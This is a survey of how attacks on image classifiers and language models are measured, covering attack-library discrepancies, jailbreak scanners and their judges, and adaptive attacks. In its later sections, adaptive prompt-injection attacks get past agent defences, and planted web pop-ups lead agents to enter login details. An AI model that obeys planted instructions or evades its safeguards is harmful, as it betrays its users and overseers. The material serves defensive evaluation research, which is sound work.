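Here ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best known attack breaks every image. A is the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the best known attack. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ has an area of ρ · ε₀ and scores 0. One that matches the best known attack on every image scores 1, or 100%.

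Suppose the model gets three clean photographs right, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 3, 6 and 11 brightness levels. Then ε₀ is 11. Another attack needs 4, 9 and 20. With perfect clean accuracy, the area under a curve is the average change, counting anything above ε₀ as ε₀:

- best known attack: A* = (3 + 6 + 11) / 3 = 6.67
- tested attack: A = (4 + 9 + 11) / 3 = 8
- optimality = (11 − 8) / (11 − 6.67) = 0.69, or 69%

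An attack's overall score for a dataset is its average score across the networks for that dataset. Scores are relative to the attacks tested so far, so adding a stronger attack later can lower all the others.

### Where the libraries disagree

These are some of the optimality scores on one CIFAR-10 network, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele trained to withstand unfamiliar attacks. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes to all the pixels.

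| Attack | Norm | Optimality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 62.1 in all five libraries that offer it |
| PGD | ℓ∞ | AdvLib 97.3, Foolbox 96.5, DeepRobust 85.4, ART 85.3, Torchattacks 85.1 |
| APGD | ℓ∞ | Inventors' code 99.0, AdvLib 97.6, ART 92.6 |
| APGD | ℓ1 | Inventors' code 89, AdvLib 72, ART 42 |
| BIM | ℓ2 | Foolbox 95.0, ART 0.7 |

FGSM takes a single step and leaves programmers few choices, and the libraries' scores for it match to the decimal. The other attacks repeat many steps and have more settings, and their scores differ between libraries. Cinà and colleagues do not explain the very large gap for BIM.

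#### APGD in ART

APGD under the ℓ1 norm scored an average of 90.9% across all five CIFAR-10 networks in its inventors' code and about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues read the code and found that ART starts the search from five points by default, while the original starts from one.

The 2,000 passes have to cover about ten budgets, which leaves roughly 200 for each. With five starts, the attack can use up to five times as many passes on one budget, so it runs out of passes before trying the smaller budgets. ART's version fooled the networks on 98.8% of images, but often with much larger changes than necessary.

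This is a difference in defaults and not clearly a bug. If the perturbation budget is fixed and the number of passes is unlimited, extra starts cannot weaken the attack. Someone running an ordinary test at a budget of 8 might therefore get a stronger attack from ART's default than from a single start.

The restarts are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, ART's APGD scored 95.8% under the ℓ2 norm, close to the original's 97.9%, but under ℓ1 it scored 12% against the original's 96%. The original code in the ℓ1 comparison is a variant that Croce and Hein designed for that norm in 2021, whereas Cinà and colleagues list ART's version as plain APGD, so part of the gap may come from comparing two different algorithms. Running ART with a single start would help separate the two causes, but Cinà and colleagues report no such test.

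#### When the original code does worse

The inventors' version is not always the best. On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored far higher than the original:

| Norm | AdvLib | Inventors' code |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 95.9% | 36.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.0% | 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib defaults to DLR, which Croce and Hein designed to work even when a network's output scores are rescaled. They did not test whether this difference caused the gap. On CIFAR-10 the two versions had similar average attack scores under both norms, so if the loss is responsible, its effect depends heavily on the network or the dataset.

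#### Batches and crashes

Batch size can also affect the result. With CIFAR-10 images in batches of 128, Torchattacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its ℓ2 version had a 5.2% success rate on the undefended network, which is the share of clean images the network already misclassifies. With one image at a time, its ℓ∞ version performed about as well as AdvLib's and the original implementation, at around 98.5% optimality.

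The failed Torchattacks runs have listed optimality scores of 56% to 71%. These scores seem inconsistent with the formula, which gives 0 to an attack that changes nothing. The success rate is the safer measure for implementations that rarely succeed.

Cinà and colleagues also found bugs that crash the program. For example, Foolbox's version of the FMN attack crashes under the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels. Testers will notice a crash, but an attack that does nothing and raises no error produces a misleadingly high robust accuracy.

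Agreement between libraries doesn't guarantee a good test either. FAB failed against Xiao and colleagues' defence in Croce and Hein's tests, and all three versions of FAB that AttackBench covers scored below 5% against the same defence under the ℓ∞ norm.

AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, so its figures don't measure how closely libraries agree on data poisoning or on privacy attacks that recover facts about the training data.

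### What a paper should report

Besides the perturbation budget and the items that Rauber and colleagues ask Foolbox users to state, a paper should give:

- whose code it used
- the loss, step size and number of starts, even if they are the defaults
- the number of steps, and the limit on forward and backward passes per image
- the batch size
- whether the code returns the last image or the best one
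- the number of runs and the spread between them, if the attack makes random choices

Testers can also run two implementations on the same images and combine the results as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

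## Have testing tools for language models made results comparable?

Results for language models are now comparable within a single benchmark, or between two runs of the same version of a scanner, but rarely across tools or papers. Shared code has not produced an agreed definition of a successful attack, and different judges (the rules or models that decide whether an attack succeeded) can give very different success rates for the same responses.

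### Why text is harder to standardise than images

Text has no natural perturbation budget, so tests of language models depend on other limits and settings. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test setups in earlier work on automated attacks. Those papers did not use a standard maximum length for the model's response, and this setting alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. For example, a judge that searches for refusal phrases will miss a refusal that comes after the cut-off.

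Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next try. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries. Two papers could therefore correctly report success rates of 5% and 64% for the same attack on the same model.

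Readers can't convert one figure into the other either, because the result depends on how the successes are spread. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 harmful requests:

| Model | Chance of success per try | ASR, one try | ASR, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on every request | 10% | 88% |
| B | 100% on ten requests, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% |

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 100 requests from a public dataset. As they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, the average one-try success rate stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual requests became much more varied. They liken comparing mismatched success rates to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

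Results on hosted language models are also hard to compare because companies change the models while people are using them, sometimes from one day to the next, as Derczynski and colleagues point out. A second team that gets a lower attack success rate a month later may have tested a different model under the same name. RobustBench entries avoid this problem because each is a file that anyone can download and test again years later.

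### How two judges can disagree about the same responses

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because success means the label is wrong. Checking an attack on a chatbot first requires someone to define which responses count as harmful in the way the attacker wanted.

Suppose a tester collects 100 responses to jailbreak attempts. Judge A counts a response as a success unless it contains a common refusal phrase. Judge B reads the whole response and counts it as a success only if the model did what the attacker wanted.

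| What the model did | Responses | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in the usual words | 50 | Failure | Failure |
| Refused in unusual words | 15 | Success | Failure |
| Wrote something harmless and irrelevant | 10 | Success | Failure |
| Apologised, then complied | 5 | Failure | Success |
| Complied | 20 | Success | Success |
| **ASR** | | **45%** | **25%** |

The judges disagree about 30 responses, and their success rates differ by 20 points. Errors can also cancel out. If the model had produced 70 refusals in the usual words, only 5 unusual refusals and no irrelevant answers, both success rates would be 25%, even though the judges would disagree about 10 responses.

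A judge's mistakes add up over repeated tries. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of harmless responses, and a tester stops at the first response it accepts. After 20 tries, the judge will have wrongly accepted a response for about 33% of requests, even if the model never complied. Testers can reduce this problem by using one judge to pick the best response and another to score it. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had instead scored an attack with the same measure the attack was built to maximise.

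Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same thing, so the tests must use the same kinds of request, limits on the attacker and way of counting tries. Each rate must also be a valid measurement. If the judge is inaccurate, sending more prompts does not make the rate valid.

### What HarmBench fixes

HarmBench is a benchmark for jailbreaks, roughly equivalent to RobustBench for image attacks. It contains 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse to carry out, of which 110 involve images. Researchers may tune their attacks and defences on only 100 of the 510.

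In a HarmBench run, the attack generates test prompts, the model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. Each answer is limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). The model always picks the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness, but HarmBench therefore does not measure how much an attacker gains by asking the same question again.

For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the software uses hashes, short fingerprints of a passage, to check responses for matches with the original. A specially trained language model judges the other text responses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that this model agrees with human judgments about as well as GPT-4 does.

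Mazeika and colleagues also tested judges on three kinds of awkward response:

- the model refuses at first, then complies anyway
- the model writes a random harmless paragraph
- the model does something harmful that the attacker did not ask for

Many judges from earlier papers did badly on these. A developer could have lowered a model's attack success rate under such a judge by changing the style of its answers, without making the model safer.

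With the conditions fixed, the team compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The earlier papers could not have supported these conclusions because they rarely tested the same attacks.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, fixes its test settings too and emphasises attacks that others can run, according to *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). But fixed tests become less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues warn that developers learn to score well against known attacks without worrying about new ones.

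Tests of agents can avoid some of the problems with judges. In AgentDojo, the simulated mailbox or bank account records what the agent did, so a program can check whether it sent the money or the message that the attacker wanted. Inspect supplies parts such as datasets, ways of questioning a model and scorers, but its users choose what to put in them, so two groups that use it may still have different requests, limits and judges.

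### How garak scores a model

Derczynski and colleagues divided the scanner garak into parts that users can replace:

1. A **generator** connects garak to the target, which can be any program that takes text and returns text.
2. A **probe** sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of weakness.
3. A **buff**, if the user wants one, changes the prompts first, for example by paraphrasing them or putting them in lower case.
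4. A **detector** judges the responses. Some detectors look for keywords and others are trained classifiers.
5. The **harness** chooses the probes and passes their results to the right detectors.

garak asks for several responses to each prompt because a single one says little about a model that answers at random. It saves every prompt, response and verdict, so another tester can apply a different judge later without running the attacks again.

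Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether its results are scientifically valid. A higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes are not on a common scale, so a model that passes 90% of one probe and 70% of another is not necessarily weaker on the second.

garak can still combine its results into one number between 1 and 5, the TBSA score. It grades each pairing of a probe and a detector from 1 (awful) to 5 (great), then takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of the two most important tiers of probes. If these means are H₁ and H₂:

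TBSA = ( 2·H₁ + H₂ ) / 3

If the first-tier grades are 5, 5 and 1, and the second-tier grades are both 4, then H₁ is 3 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) = 2.14, H₂ is 4, and the score is 2.8. Ordinary averages would give 3.8. The developers chose a formula that keeps bad failures visible, but they still call it a security risk to rely on the score without reading the full results.

CleverHans and Foolbox allow comparisons across certain releases. garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* has a stricter rule, that users should only compare scores from the same version and configuration. A newer version will most likely give the same model a worse score. The software prints a checksum, a short code computed from the run, and scores from runs with different checksums are not comparable. Mozilla.ai has a similar check for guardrails, the filters around a model. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores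 are comparable only if details such as the dataset revision match.

garak also compares each model with a reference group of recent models. garak's *Calibration* defines a Z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the target's pass rate and the group's average. Suppose the group averages 70% on a probe, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model that passes 80% gets a Z-score of +1. If the developers replace the group with newer models that average 85%, with the same spread, the unchanged model drops to −0.5. The developers recognise the trade-off, since an old group makes weak models look good and frequent updates make runs hard to compare.

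### How PyRIT differs

garak mostly sends prompts that somebody wrote in advance. Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, describe how PyRIT uses two additional language models instead, one as the attacker and one as the judge. The attacker model writes a message, the target replies, and the judge model decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. Depending on the settings, the judge gives a yes or no, a grade from 1 to 5, or a score between 0 and 1.

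PyRIT uses two models in addition to the target, and users can rewrite the instructions for both. One of them, the attacker model, writes its prompts during the test, so it can respond to the target's output. This also makes results harder to compare, because two runs may send different prompts, and a team that uses a better attacker model may find more weaknesses in the same target. A full description of a PyRIT test has to include both extra models and their instructions.

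### Four scanners on the same models

Brokman and colleagues compared garak and PyRIT with two other scanners, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, using versions from the second half of 2024. Giskard can write attacks to suit a description of the application under test, while CyberSecEval mainly tests whether a model writes insecure or malicious code. The team ran all four scanners on the same four language models with about 5,000 prompts, then labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to measure how often the scanners' judges were wrong.

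All four scanners include jailbreaks, and these were the success rates that they gave:

| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | LLaMA 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o's attack success rate was 8% or 55%, depending on the scanner. The ranking of models also changed, with Command R the weakest in three of the tests but Mistral Small the weakest in PyRIT's.

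Much of this spread probably comes from differences between the scanners' prompts, but the judges contributed too. Brokman and colleagues put the margin of error for garak's jailbreaks between 10.7% and 17.2%. In the worst case across all types of attack, garak's judges had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

The team rated the judge models in PyRIT and Giskard as more reliable than keyword rules, and rated PyRIT's the best. PyRIT's lead is uncertain because some of the figures behind it look like misprints. One is a 0.1% margin of error in a test with 20 prompts, where a single wrong verdict would be a 5% error.

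The mistakes were often simple. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the response said that the model was willing to produce unethical content. Another relied on a colon that was missing from the model's output. A judge model detected harmful information in one part of a response but marked the attack as a failure because another part contained a refusal.

Brokman and colleagues also found gaps in coverage. Only garak and CyberSecEval tested for insecure code, and only PyRIT and Giskard supported languages other than English. They recommended a shared platform for testing the scanners. They also wanted regulators to set a minimum accuracy for judges, so that a scanner could not claim to test for a weakness if its judge for that weakness was poor.

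### What has changed since 2024

The scanners now cover more kinds of attack. Brokman and colleagues counted over 20 attack-judge pairs in garak, and *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) lists 33 categories of probe. PyRIT can now convert attacks into audio, images and video, according to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026).

Results still depend on the judge, the component that decides whether an attack succeeded. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three language models and gave the same responses to two judges. One was garak's usual detector, which in most cases is a fixed rule. The other was the language model Grok-4.1, with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. The judges disagreed about more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories,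 and about more than half in six.

Disagreement doesn't show which judge is right, so the team had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the responses in the 22 categories. garak's detectors agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The difference varied a great deal by category:

| Category | garak's detector | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
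| Instructions hidden in other text | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Replay of training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |

garak's own detectors did better in four of the 22 categories, so replacing all of them was not the best choice. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after Erez and colleagues had replaced 17. Replacing every detector added $5.25 to a scan that cost just under $15, so price is not much of an obstacle.

These accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right. It agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses, but the only human who labelled them was the paper's first author. The two language models may also make the same mistakes, which would make Grok-4.1 look more accurate than it is. As the invented example showed, judges can disagree about many responses and still produce similar success rates, so the figure of 22 categories doesn't mean that 22 success rates were badly wrong. The paper also doesn't independently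 confirm the 2024 comparison, because both teams worked at Fujitsu and shared two members.

garak's developers now grade their detectors against labelled responses, some labelled by people and some by language models. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* uses three measures. Precision is the share of the detector's "successes" that are real, recall is the share of real successes that it finds, and F1 combines them:

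F1 = 2 × precision × recall / ( precision + recall )

Suppose 20 of 100 responses are real successes, and a detector flags 25 responses, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall 75% and its F1 0.67, which garak classes as "good". Yet the scan would report an ASR of 25% when the true rate is 20%, and 10 of the 25 flagged responses would be false alarms. The developers have not graded every detector, but users can look up the grades that exist.

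### Can AI agents reproduce published attacks?

Benchmarks need up-to-date attacks as well as better judges. Fang and colleagues had AI agents adapt published attacks to a shared harness, which people usually do by hand.

One agent read the paper and wrote a specification. A second wrote the code, and a third compared the code with the specification line by line, without running it. The second and third agents repeated their steps until the code passed or they reached a limit. The team then ran the attack under the original paper's conditions, with the same dataset and target model and, where feasible, the same judge.

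The agents reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers. They could consult the original code for 22 attacks and had only the papers' text for the other eight. Writing and checking the code took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack without human help, not counting the full evaluation at the end.

On average, the reproduced success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, because the higher and lower results largely cancelled out. Fourteen attacks scored higher than published, fourteen scored lower and two matched exactly. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, and six were larger than 10. Fang and colleagues report an average difference of 5.7 points, ignoring direction. Three of the differences in their table don't match the success rates next to them, and correcting these raises the average to 5.9.

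The procedure also raised the average difference to +0.26 points. If a reproduced attack fell more than 10 points short of its published rate, another agent tried to repair it, and the team kept the new version unless it did worse. Six attacks went through this repair. Attacks that scored too high did not, including one that was 20 points above its published rate. Without the repairs, the average difference would have been between −1.5 and −1.8 points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

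Scoring above the published result is also a reproduction error. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point gain partly to stronger retries, which means the agents had built a better attack than the one in the paper. The strongest version may be useful in a benchmark, but it can't be used to check the original claim.

Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, or on JailbreakBench, and they reproduced one setting for each attack. Papers with unusual data might be harder to reproduce. Half of the 30 published success rates were above 90%, so the reproduced rates for those attacks could not be much higher. For three attacks, people had judged the original responses but the team used GPT-4o, so any difference in those results could come from the change of judge.

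Access to the original code seems to help agents reproduce attacks. The eight attacks they reproduced from text alone scored on average about 4.5 points below the published rates, while the 22 reproduced with code scored about 2 points above. This comparison is rough because the attacks differ. Fang and colleagues tested the effect more directly by reproducing five attacks both with and without the code. The average attack success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. One attack gained 48.6 points from the code, and two gained only about 5. The team chose some of the five because their reproductions had exceeded the published rates by the most, so the average benefit is probably smaller for other attacks. They concluded that the code mainly supplied small details missing from the papers, such as default settings.

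The result also depends on which AI models are used to reproduce the attack. When the team used a different model to write the specification, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. With no specification, it was 94%. A low success rate in an automated benchmark may therefore reflect a poor reproduction of the attack, so it does not prove that a model resists it.

Using a shared harness, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten language models with the same requests and the same GPT-4o judge. On GPT-5.1, the average attack success rate was 29.5%, but individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average, 9.1%, yet one attack succeeded against it 82% of the time. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, so testing it with only those six would have made it look perfectly robust.

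## Does surviving a standard set of attacks show that a defence works?

Surviving a standard set of attacks shows only that those attacks failed. An attacker who knows how a defence works can design a new attack against it, called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that had near-perfect scores on public benchmarks. A few defences have survived adaptive attacks, but mostly in tests that the defences' own developers designed.

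### How a defence can fit the test

A public suite stays the same when a new defence comes out, so developers can tailor the defence to the suite. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentDojo as having 629 test cases but only four standard wordings of the hostile instruction. A filter that recognised those four wordings could block every case, but an attacker might get past it by using a different one.

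Developers can also do this without meaning to. Suppose someone builds ten versions of a filter, each of which would let through 10% of attacks in the long run, and tests each version on 100 attacks. By luck, the best of the ten will typically let through only 5 or 6. If the developer keeps that version and publishes its score, the published attack success rate will be little more than half the true rate.

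Researchers call this overfitting. In most uses of machine learning it does limited harm, since a photo app that recognises 95% of cats is still useful if its developers expected 99%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that security is different, because real attacks won't resemble the ones in the test. If 5% of hostile emails would get past a filter, an attacker can look for those and send only those. A defence's true robustness may therefore be far below the upper bound given by a fixed set of attacks.

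Some suites are easier to overfit than others. AutoAttack, the standard set for image classifiers, has fixed settings but computes new images for every model. Many tests of language models instead use the same prewritten text against every defence.

### Early lessons from image classifiers

Even an attack that computes new images can fail against an unusual defence. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences that spoil the gradient, a problem called obfuscated gradients.

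Suppose a defence rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees it. A pixel at 117 becomes 112. If it is raised very slightly, it still rounds to 112, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot make progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there. If the gradient points upward, the attacker raises the pixel from 117 to 121, which is within a budget of 8. The pixel now rounds to 128 instead of 112, so for this pixel the defence has turned a change of 4 into a change of 16.

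In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count eight defences that the 2018 paper broke and thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues broke in a 2020 study of adaptive attacks. In all, they say later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. These counts don't include the number of defences tested, so they don't give a failure rate.

Nasr and colleagues think that adaptive testing of language-model defences is worse now than testing of image-model defences was ten years ago, partly because the automated attacks are weaker. PGD takes little compute and alters images more effectively than any human can, but automated attacks on text are slow and need a lot of compute, and expert humans often do better.

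### What happened when testers adapted their attacks

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attacks run in a loop, generating candidates, trying them on the defended system, scoring the results and using the best candidates to produce the next batch. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences. The new, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains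 the model on examples of prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that held up better than most, still let through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action again. Shi and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against it 3.2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues, using a different model, reached 76% with a search that used no information about MELON's design, and 95% when the attacker knew its paper and code. Much of the attacks' success therefore came from a more intensive search and did not depend on knowledge of the defence.

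These figures may overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and their attacks on filters used the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. They tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not measure the resources needed to break it. They also matched the attack to the defence, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge is unlikely to explain the results.

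#### Web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) reports a similar test on agents that carry out tasks on websites. A browser-use agent sees a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and links, while a computer-use agent sees only the screenshot. The attacker plants an ordinary-looking pop-up, and the attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful, such as typing login details into the attacker's page.

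The team first used the same 180 pages against every defence. They then had a language model rewrite the pop-ups for each defence, with at most ten trials per page. The model had a description of the defence and feedback from each trial, but not the defence's code. These are some of the success rates:

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pages | Browser-use, adapted pages | Computer-use, fixed pages | Computer-use, adapted pages |
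|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |

SnapGuard's good scores on the fixed pages were partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and the plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots triggered that check. Because SnapGuard wasn't recognising the attack, an attacker could get past it by changing the page's appearance.

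The attack success rate against DeAction barely changed for the browser agent, but that doesn't make it a strong defence, because the fixed pages already succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% with no defence. DeAction also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs. Zhang and colleagues replaced its original guard model, so the original version might do better.

Most of the other defences failed even against attacks that had not been adapted to them. Several defences cut the success rate to nearly 0% on VPI-Bench, an older public set whose pop-ups state the malicious request openly. The new pages hide the malicious destination, and that alone defeated most of the defences. An attacker may therefore be able to beat a defence without studying it, just by using an attack that differs from the public ones.

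In the same study, Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B, a detector, on their own attack pages, and it overfitted. The attacks' success rate against the browser agent fell from 87.0% to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7%. Testing on the attack pages alone would have missed the false alarms. The 87.0% was measured on fixed pages, so the drop to 0% doesn't show what would happen if an attacker rewrote the pop-ups again.

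### Who designed the test, and how hard did they try?

Some developers report that their defences survived adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues' PromptArmor uses a second language model to find hostile instructions in incoming data and delete them before the agent reads it. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the filter, AgentDojo's four standard attacks never succeeded, whereas they succeeded 54.5% of the time without a defence.

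PromptArmor's adaptive test used AgentVigil, a tool that generates attack templates and improves them using feedback. The researchers ran it against agents protected by PromptArmor and kept the five best templates, which succeeded 0.34% of the time. Five of AgentVigil's nine authors also co-wrote PromptArmor.

The templates tuned against PromptArmor were also weak against agents with no defence, succeeding only 37.0% of the time, well below the standard attacks. PromptArmor may be very hard to evade, or the search may have been too limited to find a way past it. A team with its own attacks and no stake in the defence could help settle the question.

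In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's hidden instructions and had another language model try to extract them, improving its attempts from round to round. One defence was an output filter, ordinary code that blocks a reply if it contains text from the hidden instructions. With this filter, they report no leaks in 15,000 attempts, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attempts each, which would make 30,000.

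The scoring makes this result much less impressive. The test counted a leak only if the reply contained an exact copy of a secret, the chatbot's persona name or a long enough phrase from the instructions, which is the same kind of text the filter blocks. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the scoring would have missed a password spelled out letter by letter. The attacker also used this score to choose which attempts to improve. The score was always zero against the filter, so the attacker couldn't tell which attempts were getting closer. The experiment shows that the filter stops exact copies, but not that it keeps the secrets safe. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

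Their other results show that a defence can look strong if testing stops too early. One defence placed security rules at both the start and the end of the hidden instructions. After 25 rounds of ten attacks, the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. By round 277, an attack had scored 0.95.

Repeated attempts matter for commercial models too. VentureBeat reports the developer's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the success rate also depends heavily on where the model runs.

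An adaptive attack can also be barely stronger than a standard one. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, reports a 0% attack success rate under adaptive attacks on two benchmarks. The paper also describes a trial of another adaptive attack, AutoDojo, on AgentDojo. AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks, so the team left it out of the reported adaptive tests. That was reasonable, because surviving an attack no stronger than the originals is little further evidence that a defence works. But the adaptive attacks that developers do report need the same scrutiny.

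Some defences can reasonably be expected to last longer than others. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe systems that enforce fixed rules on an agent's actions from outside the model. If a rule lets the email assistant send mail only to addresses that the user typed, an attacker who persuades the model to forward private mail still has to find a gap in the rule. Several such systems reportedly eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but those scores alone don't show what an attacker who had studied the rules could do.

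### Why outsiders need the defence's code

Outsiders can test a defence much more thoroughly if they can run it, change parts of it and see why an attack failed. Nasr and colleagues ask developers to publish their code and give people an easy way to interact with the defence. Code isn't always essential: the same team broke Model Armor, a proprietary Google filter, more than 90% of the time. But a team without the code may spend its time guessing how the defence works, and a failed attack is then weak evidence that the defence is good.

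A paper describing a defence is a poor substitute for the defence's code. In early experiments for AutoAdvExBench, Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that giving an AI agent the paper as well as the code did not help it break the defence and sometimes made it do worse. They note that the 2020 study made a similar point about human attackers, who learn more from a defence's code than from an imperfect description of it.

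#### AutoAdvExBench

The AutoAdvExBench benchmark measures whether AI agents can break published image defences on their own. It contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, and 24 simplified versions from a Google self-study course. The agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defended classifier. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean images. The agent can make any number of attempts.

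The specially built agent works in four steps:

1. Get the defended classifier to run on an image.
2. Make it possible to compute gradients through the whole defence, including any rounding or filtering.
3. Try a one-step attack to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend it to a repeated attack such as PGD.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many attempts therefore ended before the agent attacked anything.

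The conference version, from July 2025, has higher scores. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these shares of defences broken:

| Attacker | Real research code | Simplified versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The large gap suggests that many defences in this benchmark survive more because their code is messy and hard to run than because of their design. In the March tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an outdated version of the framework, because the agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

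People also have trouble running published defence code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started with 211 papers on defences that had public code, and could not get most of it to run after a few hours of work. They stress that this doesn't mean the papers were wrong. Code that won't run is less likely to be tested independently, so a defence can remain unbroken because nobody has managed to test it.

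The July 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), agents mostly recombined ideas from existing attacks, and the resulting attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods on jailbreak and prompt-injection benchmarks. If agents can do this reliably for new defences, adaptive testing could become easy enough to be routine. *Claudini* also warns that some benchmarks become less meaningful once agents can optimise against them directly. A developer could use the same kind of agent to tune a defence to a public test suite.

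### What a fixed suite is good for

A fixed suite is an easy way to find weak defences, because a failure is much more informative than a pass. If a ready-made attack breaks a defence, nobody needs to design a new attack to prove it weak. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that developers had tested several defences mainly with a single hostile instruction. Three of the defences, StruQ, SecAlign and Instruction Hierarchy, were vulnerable to existing attacks, and more so to adaptive ones. A broader fixed suite could have exposed these weaknesses before publication.

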